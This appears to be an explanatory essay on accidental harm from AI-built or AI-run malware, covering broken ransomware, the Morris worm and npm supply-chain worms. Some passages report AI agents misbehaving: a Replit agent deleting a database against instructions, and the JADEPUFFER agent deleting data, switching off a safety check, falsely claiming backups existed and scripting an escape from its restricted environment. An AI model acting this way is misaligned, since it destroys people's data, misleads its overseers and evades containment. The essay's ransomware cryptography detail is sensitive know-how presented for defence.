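# Accidental damage by unskilled people using AI-built tools they do not understand

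## What counts as an accident when the operator meant to do harm?

AI models can now write working software from a plain-language description. People who cannot program use these models to build tools, which they then run without understanding how they work. Some want a website or a tidier mailbox, while others want to break into computers and extort money. An operator is anyone who runs a tool, whether or not they built it. A novice is an operator who could not have built the tool without help and cannot check what it does. When a tool does something its operator did not foresee, other people may lose data, money or privacy.

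Sicarii, a criminal operation that appeared in December 2025, offers ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. Researchers at the security company Halcyon found a coding error that prevents anyone, including the criminals, from restoring the files, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. "You won't get anything useful back," Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser told anyone thinking of paying. The researchers think, with moderate confidence, that the developers may have used AI tools that contributed to the error. The recorded damage is small, and Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) reports a single claimed victim. The case is hard to classify because the attack was deliberate, but its worst effect, the permanent loss of files, appears to be a mistake, since the criminals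 presumably wanted victims to have a reason to pay.

### Aim, understanding and outcome

Unplanned harm is harm that the operator neither intended nor expected. Criminals can cause it as well as innocent people, because the definition depends only on how the outcome differed from the operator's plan. When the operator is a criminal, only part of the damage is unplanned. Sicarii's operators meant to lock files and frighten the owner, so only the permanent loss was unplanned. A tool that fails to run also departs from the plan, but it does not count because it harms nobody.

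This section distinguishes what the operator wanted, how well the operator understood the tool, and what happened. The operator's plan can be harmful or harmless, and it can work or fail, which gives four combinations. The ransomware gang 0APT, which surfaced in January 2026, is an example of a harmful plan that works. Halcyon's *0APT* (2026) credits the gang with sound, working encryption, although the gang inflated its count of victims. The programmer Willison (2025) gives an example of harmless plans that work in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, where he mentions having published more than 80 small experiments that an AI model coded.

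| | Outcome as planned | Outcome beyond the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful aim** | 0APT's ransomware locks files as its makers designed it to | Sicarii's ransomware locks files that nobody can restore |
| **Innocent aim** | Willison's small AI-coded experiments do their job | An AI agent on the coding platform Replit deletes a user's database in July 2025, against explicit instructions |

Unplanned harm is the right-hand column, both rows of it, and that column is the subject from here on.

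The table does not sort cases by how well the operator understands the tool. Ransomware may work perfectly or misfire whether a novice or an expert uses it. Poor understanding is one possible reason a case falls on the right side of the table, but whether it is the usual reason is an empirical question.

### How a tool gets ahead of its operator

Encryption scrambles a file with a secret value, the key, and nobody can unscramble the file in any practical amount of time without the right key. Ransomware works as a business only because the attacker has the key and the victim doesn't. A victim who pays expects a decryptor, the program and keys that restore the files. If nobody has kept the key, the ransomware has become a wiper, software that destroys data beyond recovery, even if it leaves a ransom note. The operator may not notice, because scrambled files look the same on the day of the attack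 whether or not a key still exists.

Sicarii is also ransomware sold as a service. One group writes the software and recruits affiliates, who break into victims' networks and run it, usually for a share of the ransom. The affiliate is the operator but may never have seen the code, so a developer's error can reach victims through someone who did not make it and had no way to catch it.

A worm is software that copies itself from one system to another without a person directing each step, so it can spread further than its operator planned. The operator picks the first target and perhaps none of the others, which is how the Morris worm of 1988 went far beyond its author's intentions. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions on computer systems and chooses each one itself, so it can take actions its operator did not plan. The operator supplies a goal and may learn about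 a bad step only from its effects.

Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI model and using the result without reading or understanding the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, in a post that Willison reproduces. Karpathy described accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back to the model until they went away, and thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". As an expert, he could have read the code, whereas a novice who works the same way could not.

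In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) judges vibe coding by who gets hurt by the bugs. Willison considers it fine for a personal tool but "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use. Willison also admits to no longer reviewing every line that coding agents write, even for serious projects, because the agents so often get it right. Each success that goes unreviewed raises the chance of trusting the agent at the wrong moment. Willison has 25 years of programming experience, so beginners are no longer the only people who don't know what their software does, though they are worse placed to recover from that ignorance.

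### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk commonly divide harms into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argued that it leaves out a good deal. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing.

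They added a structural perspective to these, which looks at how a technology changes the conditions under which people make decisions. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, the interlocking schedules of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, which helped to bring on and widen the war. The trains ran as intended, and the harm did not depend on anyone misusing them.

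A botched extortion is misuse judged by its motive and an accident judged by its mechanism. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, either a person who misused the technology or a system that misbehaved. In the Sicarii case, the last step involved both. The usual remedies fit no better. People try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and accidents by making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Hardly anyone would propose the second approach for a ransomware developer.

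I think calling all of the harm "misuse" causes trouble when somebody has to estimate its size. The label may be good enough for prevention, because keeping the tool away from the extortionist would prevent both the planned and the unplanned harm.

An analyst who classifies the case as misuse will base the estimate on what extortionists want. Extortionists want their victims to still have something to buy back, so the estimate will leave out permanent loss.

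It is also unclear whether an AI system failed in the sense used in the older literature. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warned of a growing danger from fragile machine-learning systems that fail unpredictably inside cars, power plants or hospitals. Sicarii's failure was in ordinary software that an AI tool may have helped to write.

The structural perspective explains more about how such cases happen. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The market for ransomware affiliates is a background condition comparable to this competitive pressure, because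 it separates the people who write the software from the people who run it. That may help explain why botched attacks happen, but it does not settle whether any particular attack should be called an accident.

*TASRA* (2023), a finer taxonomy that covers AI risks to whole societies, runs into the same difficulty. Its decision tree sorts harms by whose actions led to them and whether those actions were deliberate. It has separate branches for impacts that are "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected", for willful indifference, and for criminal weaponization. A criminal's worm that spreads further than the criminal expected fits at least two of these branches, but a decision tree assigns each case to only one.

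All of these schemes depend on the operator's motive, which outsiders usually have to infer. The Decoder's *JadePuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* recounts how an AI agent, in the operation that researchers call JADEPUFFER, demanded Bitcoin for data although nobody had saved the key. Penta Security's *Ransomware Without Hands on the Keyboard* leaves open whether that was deliberate or a mistake. There is some doubt about Sicarii's motive too. Check Point's researchers suspect that the gang's loud Israeli branding is a performance or a false flag, Computer Weekly reported. If its operators wanted to destroy files and disguise this as extortion, the loss should be classed as deliberate. Calling it an accident depends mostly on the assumption that they wanted to be paid.

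### Not knowing and not caring

The word "accident" can also sound like an excuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter suggested that negligent but unintended harm sits somewhere between accident and misuse, a middle ground for which criminal law has more exact words.

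The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind. If a victim's files are permanently lost, an operator who wanted that result acted purposely, and one who was practically certain it would happen acted knowingly. An operator who consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the loss was reckless. One who was unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it was negligent. For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

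A ransomware affiliate who has never wondered whether the decryptor works is at most negligent about the permanent loss of the victim's data. An affiliate who has heard that earlier victims paid and got nothing, and who carries on anyway, is reckless. Both cases count as unplanned harm as long as the operator did not actually expect the loss, which rules out an operator who was practically certain of it.

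The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* treats "extreme indifference" as an aggravated form of recklessness, in which the person is aware of the risk and the conduct is an extreme deviation from reasonable care. On this definition, an indifferent operator must have some idea of what might break. A warning might stop an operator who does not know that a tool can destroy data, but it would add little to what an indifferent operator already knows.

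The law is less settled on whether punishment should follow the plan or the outcome. One provision of the *Model Penal Code* favors the plan. If defendants were mistaken about the facts, but would have been guilty of another offense had the facts been as they supposed, they face only the grade of that other offense. In *Dean v. U.S.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court favored the outcome, upholding a bank robber's extra sentence for firing a gun even though it went off by accident. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009), the Court saw nothing strange in holding lawbreakers responsible for results they did not intend.

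According to ABA Journal's *High Court Upholds Minimum Gun Penalty for ‘Bungling Bank Robber’*, Chief Justice John Roberts advised criminals who want to avoid the penalty to lock or unload the gun, handle it with care, leave it at home or, best of all, not commit the felony. *Dean* is a ruling on one gun statute and does not address software, but in it the court held a criminal responsible for something it called an accident.

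### Borrowed tools and new ones

Attackers were using tools they did not understand long before AI coding. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, describes *script kiddies* as people who do mischief with programs that others wrote, often without understanding them. It also uses the term for people who paste code together with no mental model of what it does, treating it as magical incantations, which is close to vibe coding. TechTarget's *script kiddie* distinguishes script kiddies, who have no interest in learning how their tools work, from inexperienced attackers who try to learn.

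In two well-known cases, the attackers built little of what they used. According to SecurityWeek, Michael Calce knocked websites offline with downloaded tools, and Jeffrey Lee Parson, an 18-year-old from Minnesota, made a few changes to an existing worm. Such attacks usually do minimal damage, according to the Jargon File, because the security community already knows most of the tools.

That reassurance depends on the tool being old. If a program has circulated for years, other attackers have run it, defenders have taken it apart, and somebody has probably noticed if it does more than it should. A new program that an AI model writes for a novice has no such history. It may fail harmlessly, or it may do something that neither the novice nor the defenders have seen before.

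The novice also cannot judge such a program by its appearance. Willison can now produce a project in half an hour with a hundred saved revisions, polished documentation and thorough tests, and cannot tell it by looking from one built with great care, even among personal projects. Willison now gives more weight to whether anyone has used the software for a while. That check may not help with a newly commissioned attack tool, because its first real use may be the attack.

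## Why does some AI-built ransomware destroy data that nobody can restore?

When a ransomware program is first used in a real attack, the operator can see within minutes that the victim's files no longer open. Nobody learns whether the files can be restored until a victim pays, which may take weeks or never happen. In three cases from 2026, Sicarii, VECT and JADEPUFFER, the attacker's software encrypted the data but discarded something needed to restore it. The researchers who caught the JADEPUFFER attack say an AI agent carried it out, while AI authorship of Sicarii and VECT is only suspected.

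### Losing the record

Only someone who has the key and every other value used in the encryption can reverse it. Ransomware typically generates a random key on the victim's machine, where it exists at first only in working memory. If the program ends without saving the key or sending it somewhere, the key is lost.

A criminal needs a copy of the key that encrypted the files, stored so that the victim can't read it. Ransomware usually does this with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. The ransomware carries the public key, uses it to encrypt the key to the files, and leaves the encrypted copy on the victim's machine. The victim pays for the private key, which the attacker keeps.

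Many ciphers also need a nonce, a number that the program combines with the key so that the same key never scrambles two pieces of data in the same way. A nonce doesn't have to be secret, and programs often store it unencrypted beside the scrambled data, but nobody can restore the data without it, even with the key. The nonces in VECT are 12 bytes long, which allows about 8 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Someone who had the right key and could test a trillion nonces a second would need about 2.5 billion years to try them all.

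Discarding one of these values causes no error to alert anyone. The developers could catch the loss by testing their decryptor on realistic files, but they may not have done so, or may not have written a decryptor yet.

### Sicarii discards the private key

Halcyon reported in January 2026 that Sicarii generates a new key pair each time it runs, encrypts files with it and then discards the private key. The affiliate who ran it therefore cannot decrypt the files, and neither can the developers, because they have no master key that works on them.

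How much data Sicarii's one claimed victim lost is not public. The case matters mostly because even the attackers cannot help recover any of the encrypted files, regardless of file size, settings or which version of events is true. That is why Halcyon advised so bluntly against paying.

### VECT works on small files

VECT's ransomware fails only partly, which makes the fault harder to catch. The group appeared on a Russian-language cybercrime forum in December 2025 and rents out ransomware for Windows, Linux and ESXi, a VMware system that runs many virtual machines on one server. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), published on April 28, found the same fault in all three versions. When a file is larger than 128 KB, VECT encrypts four pieces of it, each with its own nonce, a value needed for decryption, but saves only the last nonce. The other three are neither saved on the victim's disk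 nor sent to the operator, so nobody can decrypt those pieces. An older ESXi version already had the fault, so the group had apparently shipped it from the start without noticing.

For files of 128 KB or less, VECT uses a single nonce and saves it. Anyone with the key can restore those files completely.

In the ransom note, the criminals offer to decrypt up to four "small files" as a sample before payment, without defining "small". A victim who sent in four short text documents would get them all back intact, and might reasonably conclude that the criminals could restore the rest. An affiliate watching the exchange would probably conclude the same. The criminals also warn that victims who modify their files or try other recovery software will damage them permanently. If a large database then failed to open after payment, the affiliate could say the victim had damaged it this way, and might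 even believe it.

The program's settings are also misleading. The Linux and ESXi versions offer three modes, from a fast partial encryption to a default that is supposed to encrypt the whole file. Check Point Research found that the program reads the operator's choice but never uses it, so every mode encrypts the same four pieces of a file.

Many people could have made this mistake. Ransomware groups usually admit affiliates based on reputation or for a fee, but VECT made a deal with the cybercrime forum BreachForums that let every registered member use VECT's ransomware, negotiation platform and leak site. All members received access keys by private message. Check Point's researchers got into the system through their own forum account.

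VECT had also announced a partnership with TeamPCP to extort companies exposed by that group's attacks. In March 2026, TeamPCP had planted malicious code in several popular software packages, including LiteLLM and the security scanner Trivy. VECT's leak site listed only two victims in April, both from the TeamPCP attacks. Check Point also mentions two victims that VECT claimed in January. These are very unlikely to be the same two, because TeamPCP's attacks came later, so the number of claimed victims may be four. There could be others, since leak sites are mainly used to pressure victims who have not paid. Nothing published suggests that mass access had led to widespread attacks by then.

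### How much of a large file is gone?

Check Point's table of VECT's behavior implies that most files lose much less than its text claims, which is that "the first three quarters of every large file" are unrecoverable. VECT changes only four pieces of each file, beginning at the start and at the one-quarter, one-half and three-quarter marks, and none is longer than 32 KB. Three of these pieces are lost, so the loss is at most 96 KB, however large the file is.

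The figures below are a calculation from Check Point's published limits. Check Point did not publish them itself.

| Size of file | Permanently lost | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 128 KB | 96 KB | 75% |
| 1 MB | 96 KB | 9.4% |
| 100 MB | 96 KB | 0.09% |
| 1 GB | 96 KB | 0.009% |

"Three quarters" is therefore right only at the bottom of the range. For some virtual disks, even 96 KB is too high, because the ESXi version skips pieces that contain only zeros.

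A small loss can still make a file useless. Many formats begin with information that a program needs to read the rest of the file, such as a database's description of its layout or a virtual disk's map of its partitions. VECT scrambles the beginning of every large file (unless the beginning is one of those empty stretches on an ESXi disk). Software may then fail to open a 1 GB database even though more than 99.98% of it is untouched. A long plain-text log would still be legible except for three patches.

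Check Point calls VECT a wiper. The word fairly describes what a company finds when it tries to open its files, but it overstates how much data is physically gone. A specialist might salvage a good deal from a large file, though Check Point doesn't report trying. Beyond that, the attackers' decryptor could recover only the fourth piece.

### JADEPUFFER never stored its key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from end to end. Sysdig, where Clark directs threat research, published the account on July 1. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that the attack took place in late June.

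The agent got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and other secrets. It then used that server to attack another one, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that holds the settings a company's programs depend on. The agent encrypted all 1,342 configuration records on the second server, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in the database. The encryption key appeared once in the program's output. As far as Clark could tell, the agent's code never stored the key or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not get the records back even by paying.

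Clark treats the key as lost, but there is a small chance that a copy survives. The agent was evidently reading the results of its own commands, because at one point it went from a failed login to a working correction in 31 seconds. The printed key may have passed through its session in the same way, and if the operator kept logs, they could contain it.

After encrypting data, the agent deleted whole databases, noting in code comments which ones were worth most. Clark has blacked out most of the names, but the legible parts refer to customers and users. When one deletion failed because other data depended on the data it targeted, the agent switched off the check and tried again. It claimed in a comment that the data was already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of any copying. If nothing was copied, the encryption key could not have restored these databases, even if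 it had been stored carefully, because the agent had deleted them.

The agent was good at fixing mistakes that produced an error, such as a rejected password or a blocked deletion. Encrypting records with a key that nobody keeps produces no error, so the agent had nothing to react to. If failing to keep the key was a mistake, this would explain why the agent missed it despite being so persistent at every other step. The operator's instructions are not public, but we might have learned from them whether anyone meant the data to be recoverable.

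### One real victim and a probable decoy

Security companies often leave vulnerable machines exposed on the internet as decoys to record what attackers do. The Langflow server in this case was probably one. Clark never says so outright, but refers to a stolen file landing "inside the jail", where the system logged it as a captured artifact, and to "planted" text that the agent read and acted on. Only months earlier, Sysdig was watching attacks on a fleet of vulnerable Langflow decoys, according to a Sysdig report cited in CSO Online's *Attackers exploit critical Langflow RCE within hours as CISA sounds alarm* (2026). The operator also came back to the same server in July, after Sysdig had publicized the attack, and found it still open, whereas an ordinary company would presumably have closed it.

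Clark calls the database server the victim's production server, meaning one in daily use, and distinguishes it from the Langflow machine throughout. Sysdig has not named the victim. The June attack therefore had one real victim, and Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had seen no operations against others.

Sysdig learned what happened on the database server from the commands it captured on the Langflow machine. The figure of 1,342 comes from the agent itself, which added it to the ransom note two minutes after posting the note. This is good evidence of what the agent did, but it can't show what the victim permanently lost. That depends on backups that only the victim knows about, and the victim has published nothing.

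### Who was directing the agent?

Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the attack, supplied the servers behind it and chosen the victim. Somebody had probably also obtained the database administrator's password beforehand, because the agent logged in with it but had not found it during the attack. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* said that some early coverage, which described the attack as run "without any human oversight", did not give quite the full picture.

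*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the ransomware's operator was unskilled. His reasons are that the operator let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the keys, and that the ransom note did not contain the operator's own Bitcoin address.

The missing key is strong evidence of incompetence if the operator wanted to be paid. The Bitcoin address is weaker evidence than Walton suggests. It is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the AI model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it also belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions and is now empty. Clark could not tell whether the model had produced the address from memory or the operator had supplied it.

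On either reading of the address, the operator fits the previous section's description of a novice fairly well. They had the means to start an attack and did not check what it was doing. One attack isn't enough to tell whether the same person could have managed it without an AI model.

### The July campaign had a way to keep its keys

The operator returned within weeks with a better tool. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on July 20, describes ENCFORGE, a purpose-built ransomware program that looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models and their training data. Its ransom note gives the same contact address as in June, which Clark considers the strongest sign of a single operator.

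ENCFORGE encrypts the key to the files with a public key built into the program. Whoever has the matching private key should be able to restore the data, so the new design does not repeat June's failure. The program also avoids encrypting a file twice if it is interrupted and has to restart. Clark also found a reference to a companion program for generating keys. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the operator still has the private key or has a working decryptor. In the ransom note, the operator threatens to delete the victim's key after seven days.

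Clark describes ENCFORGE as encrypting files in a way that a private key can reverse. The files therefore remain recoverable until the operator loses the key or carries out the threat to delete it, which fits poorly with Clark's presentation of ENCFORGE as ransomware built to destroy AI models. The destruction Clark has in mind depends on the victim having no usable backup. Clark estimates that retraining a company's model would then cost between $75,000 and $500,000, and more if the training data had been on the same machine.

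It isn't clear that ENCFORGE locked any files. The agent tried to download it and failed, then spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts meant to break out of its restricted environment and run the program on the underlying machine. Clark says that this produced a working escape but gives no count of encrypted files, and the researchers got their own copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server. The Langflow machine where this happened was probably a decoy, so the July campaign may have harmed nobody.

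The improvement also makes it harder to tell whether Walton is right to describe an amateur. A person can get a better program in a few weeks without learning any cryptography, by buying it or asking an AI model for it, and Clark doesn't establish who wrote ENCFORGE.

### What victims can do

Paying a ransom makes sense only if the criminals can deliver, and in these cases the answer depends on which program did the damage.

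| Attack | What the attackers could restore after payment |
|---|---|
| Sicarii | Nothing |
| VECT | Files up to 128 KB, and one piece of each larger file |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Nothing, unless a log preserved the key; the deleted databases would still be gone |
| JADEPUFFER, July 2026 | Possibly everything, if the operator has kept the private key |

A victim should therefore find out exactly which ransomware is on the machines, and which version, before negotiating. The version matters because developers can correct their mistakes. Check Point Research expects that a future release of VECT could fix its flaws, and the JADEPUFFER operator changed methods within weeks.

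A sample decryption is useful only if the sample resembles what the victim needs back. Decrypting four small documents would not have shown whether a VECT victim's databases could be recovered. A large database or disk image is a much better test, though the criminal may refuse it, and success would prove only that this one file was recoverable.

Some victims pay instead to stop criminals from publishing stolen data, and a broken decryptor doesn't remove that threat. In VECT's ransom note, the attackers say they have copied databases and backups, although the group's own data-theft tool was not yet available when Check Point looked. ENCFORGE cannot send data anywhere, and Clark saw no sign of theft in the July session and no leak site. A JADEPUFFER victim would therefore have had less reason to pay to prevent publication, and in June the payment might have gone to a stranger's wallet.

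No payment to any of these operators has been publicly confirmed. The deposits in the June wallet don't show that a victim paid, because the address appears in so much documentation that anyone could have sent money to it. The warning that payment won't work is based on analysis of the code, and no victim has described paying and getting nothing back. Such an account would add little for files encrypted by Sicarii or larger files encrypted by VECT, because the values needed to decrypt them no longer exist anywhere.

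More victims may face this problem. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, considers the attack code that AI agents currently produce unreliable and likely to lead to broken extortion demands. It expects the next ransomware campaign of this kind to come from an unknown group or one with little reputation. Because a new group has no track record, its victims can't ask whether earlier victims got their files back, as they could with an established gang.

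Backups are then the only dependable way to recover the data, and they have to be out of the attacker's reach. VECT attacks network drives as well as local ones, deletes the recovery copies that Windows keeps, and shuts down backup software on Linux and ESXi. Clark recommends copies that are offline or immutable, meaning that nobody can alter them, and wants companies to back up their AI models too. The June attack is a reason to include configuration records, which are easier to forget than customer data. Even a good backup restores data only as it was on the day the backup was made, and an untested backup, like an untested decryptor, can fail when somebody needs it.

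Victims should also keep the damaged files. VECT leaves most of a large file readable, and a specialist may be able to use that part. Police sometimes seize a gang's servers and release the keys they find. This could one day help victims of ENCFORGE, but not victims of Sicarii, because Sicarii's private keys never reached a server.

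## What happens when self-spreading code does more than its author planned?

A mistake in a worm can affect machines that its operator never heard of, whereas ransomware with a missing key ruins data on the machines its operator attacked. The damage from a worm can also continue after the operator notices it. The best-documented example is still the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released on November 2, 1988.

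### One time in seven

Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was, according to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991). His program was supposed to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. *Morris Worm*, a summary by the security company Radware, attributes another purpose to Morris, which was to measure the size of the network.

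Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distrusted all such explanations. He had fought the worm at Purdue University and wrote the account before any trial or public statement by Morris. The program contained nothing that would deliberately damage a system, but it also had no way to stop its own spread. Spafford concluded that Morris probably meant it to spread widely and did not mean to destroy data at once, but he did not rule out that Morris wanted to clog the network.

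If the court's account is right, Morris did not intend the overload. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and make the worm easier to detect, so the program checked whether a machine already had a copy. Because Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, he had the program copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out any copies that had built up.

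Robert Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would return to the same machine. According to Spafford's chronology, a computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If every attempt had reached a machine already running a copy, the worm's one-in-seven rule for keeping duplicates would have added about 32 more copies in under eight hours. Many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

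The rule may not have caused all the extra copies. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who took the program apart at MIT, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check itself was unreliable, so some machines would have collected extra copies even without the rule. Morris was not a novice. He had written the program himself, and the court noted his "significant computer experience and expertise".

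### How many computers?

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. Most accounts say there were about 6,000, a figure that GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the investigative office of the U.S. Congress, traced to the press. The figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole network of about 60,000, but other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

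The programmer and essayist Paul Graham claims in *The Submarine* (2005) that he was present when the figure was "cooked up" by multiplying one guess by another. He adds that nobody can now correct it, because people removed the worm by restarting their machines, which destroyed all trace of it. Spafford estimated that the worm affected under 5% of machines, or fewer than 3,000, which agrees with the Harvard estimate.

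The cost is just as uncertain. The same Harvard researcher estimated total losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported costs of $172,500 between them, mostly for staff time, so the bottom of that range is too low if their figures are correct. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it do so.

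### Why a small misjudgement matters so much

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same arithmetic applies to worms. An outbreak grows if each infected machine infects more than one other on average, and shrinks until it dies out if the average is below one.

The table below shows the total number of infections so far, starting from a single infected machine and assuming there are always plenty of fresh targets.

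| New infections caused by each machine, on average | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 1,281 |
| 1.2 | 32 | about 54,600 |

After ten rounds, the outbreaks averaging 0.9 and 1.1 new infections per copy differ by only about a dozen machines, a gap that chance alone could produce. After fifty, the 0.9 outbreak has died out and the 1.1 outbreak has passed a thousand machines. In practice, growth slows once most of the vulnerable machines have a copy, but by then the damage is widespread.

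An author can't look up beforehand how their code will spread, because that depends on other people's computers: how many share a weakness, how they are connected and how fast their owners react. Testing the code doesn't settle the question either. Federal officials told Spafford that Cornell's records showed early versions of Morris's worm running in tests on campus machines, but those tests did not prepare Morris for a network of 60,000 computers.

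He wanted the worm to reach many machines, but he misjudged how many copies would pile up on each. This is slightly different from misjudging a reproduction number, but the two are connected because a machine with several copies would also infect others faster, as Eichin and Rochlis pointed out.

### Why the author cannot call it back

Every copy of a worm runs on somebody else's machine, so stopping the outbreak requires the owners of those machines to hear about it and then act.

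When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list at 3:34 a.m. on November 3. It included brief instructions for stopping the worm. By Spafford's chronology, this was about ten and a half hours after the worm's first known run, and thousands of machines were already infected. The warning took well over 24 hours to get through because the worm had overloaded the machines and networks that carried the mail.

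The defenders made the delay worse. Many sites cut off their mail service when they learned that the worm was using it. Eichin and Rochlis called this a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and people were sending the repairs by mail. Some critical messages arrived up to twenty hours late. Spafford sent a warning at 8:18 that morning, and the University of Maryland received it at nine in the evening.

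*Worm propagation modelling, with arithmetic*, by Bassill, concludes from a simple model that worms spread faster than any defence that depends on a person stepping in. That is about right for the first night of the Morris worm. But people removed it from most sites within two days, largely because university experts knew one another and worked together. Monitors still recorded infection attempts until early December.

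### Punishment for damage nobody intended

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The statute then covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that "intentionally" also applied to the damage, so prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to stop people using their computers.

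The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991, holding that the government had to prove intent only for the access. The judges relied mainly on how Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" in front of both the access and the damage, whereas the 1986 version put "intentionally" in front of the access alone. They also considered why Congress had required intent, which was to protect people who stumble into someone else's files, and Morris's access had not been accidental. A House committee's description of the offense as "malicious damage" gave Morris some support, but the judges gave it less weight.

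Congress has since divided the offense into three, which now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 18, § 1030*:

- Knowingly sending out a program and intentionally causing damage carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense.
- Breaking in intentionally and causing damage recklessly carries up to five.
- Breaking in intentionally and causing damage and loss, with no requirement about the offender's state of mind toward the damage, carries up to one.

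The two longer terms usually apply only if the harm passes a threshold, such as $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers within a year, which a spreading worm could do quickly. For the middle offense, prosecutors must prove both intentional access and recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019).

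In Britain, under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, people who knowingly do something unauthorized to a computer face up to ten years in prison if they intend to impair a computer or are reckless about doing so. The intent or recklessness need not concern any particular machine, so the section can apply to someone who writes a worm without choosing its victims. Section 3ZA, added later, covers serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and recklessness is enough there too. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or seriously risks death, injury or serious harm to national security.

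A novice's ignorance would therefore affect liability differently in the two countries. If recklessness requires awareness of the risk, as it does in the *Model Penal Code*, a novice who never thought about damage would not be guilty under either of these British sections, but could still face other charges. In the United States, the same person could still be guilty of the third offense if the break-in itself was intentional.

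### Shai-Hulud

The best-known worms of the past fifteen months spread among software developers. Programmers usually rely on ready-made packages from public libraries such as npm, which serves the JavaScript language, and those packages download others. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, steals passwords and access keys from developers' machines. If it finds publishing keys, it uses them to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages.

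CISA, the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, said the worm's first wave affected more than 500 packages. The second wave, in November 2025, affected roughly 800. The security company Wiz found more than 25,000 code repositories that the worm had filled with stolen material. Further waves under the name Mini Shai-Hulud followed in 2026, and the worm's source code became public in May.

Reports differ on how many packages its successor, ChainDrop, affected. On August 5, 2026, Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported over 400, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported over 1,300. The two billion monthly installs measure how popular the packages normally are, not the number of victims, since only people who downloaded a poisoned version would have been exposed.

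Later outbreaks involved far fewer packages. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September, researchers at the security company Aikido found an already documented version of Shai-Hulud in four new package releases, after it had been absent for 111 days. On October 8, a variant got into a single package, Tensorlake. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) judged that such worms had by then gone from novel to ordinary.

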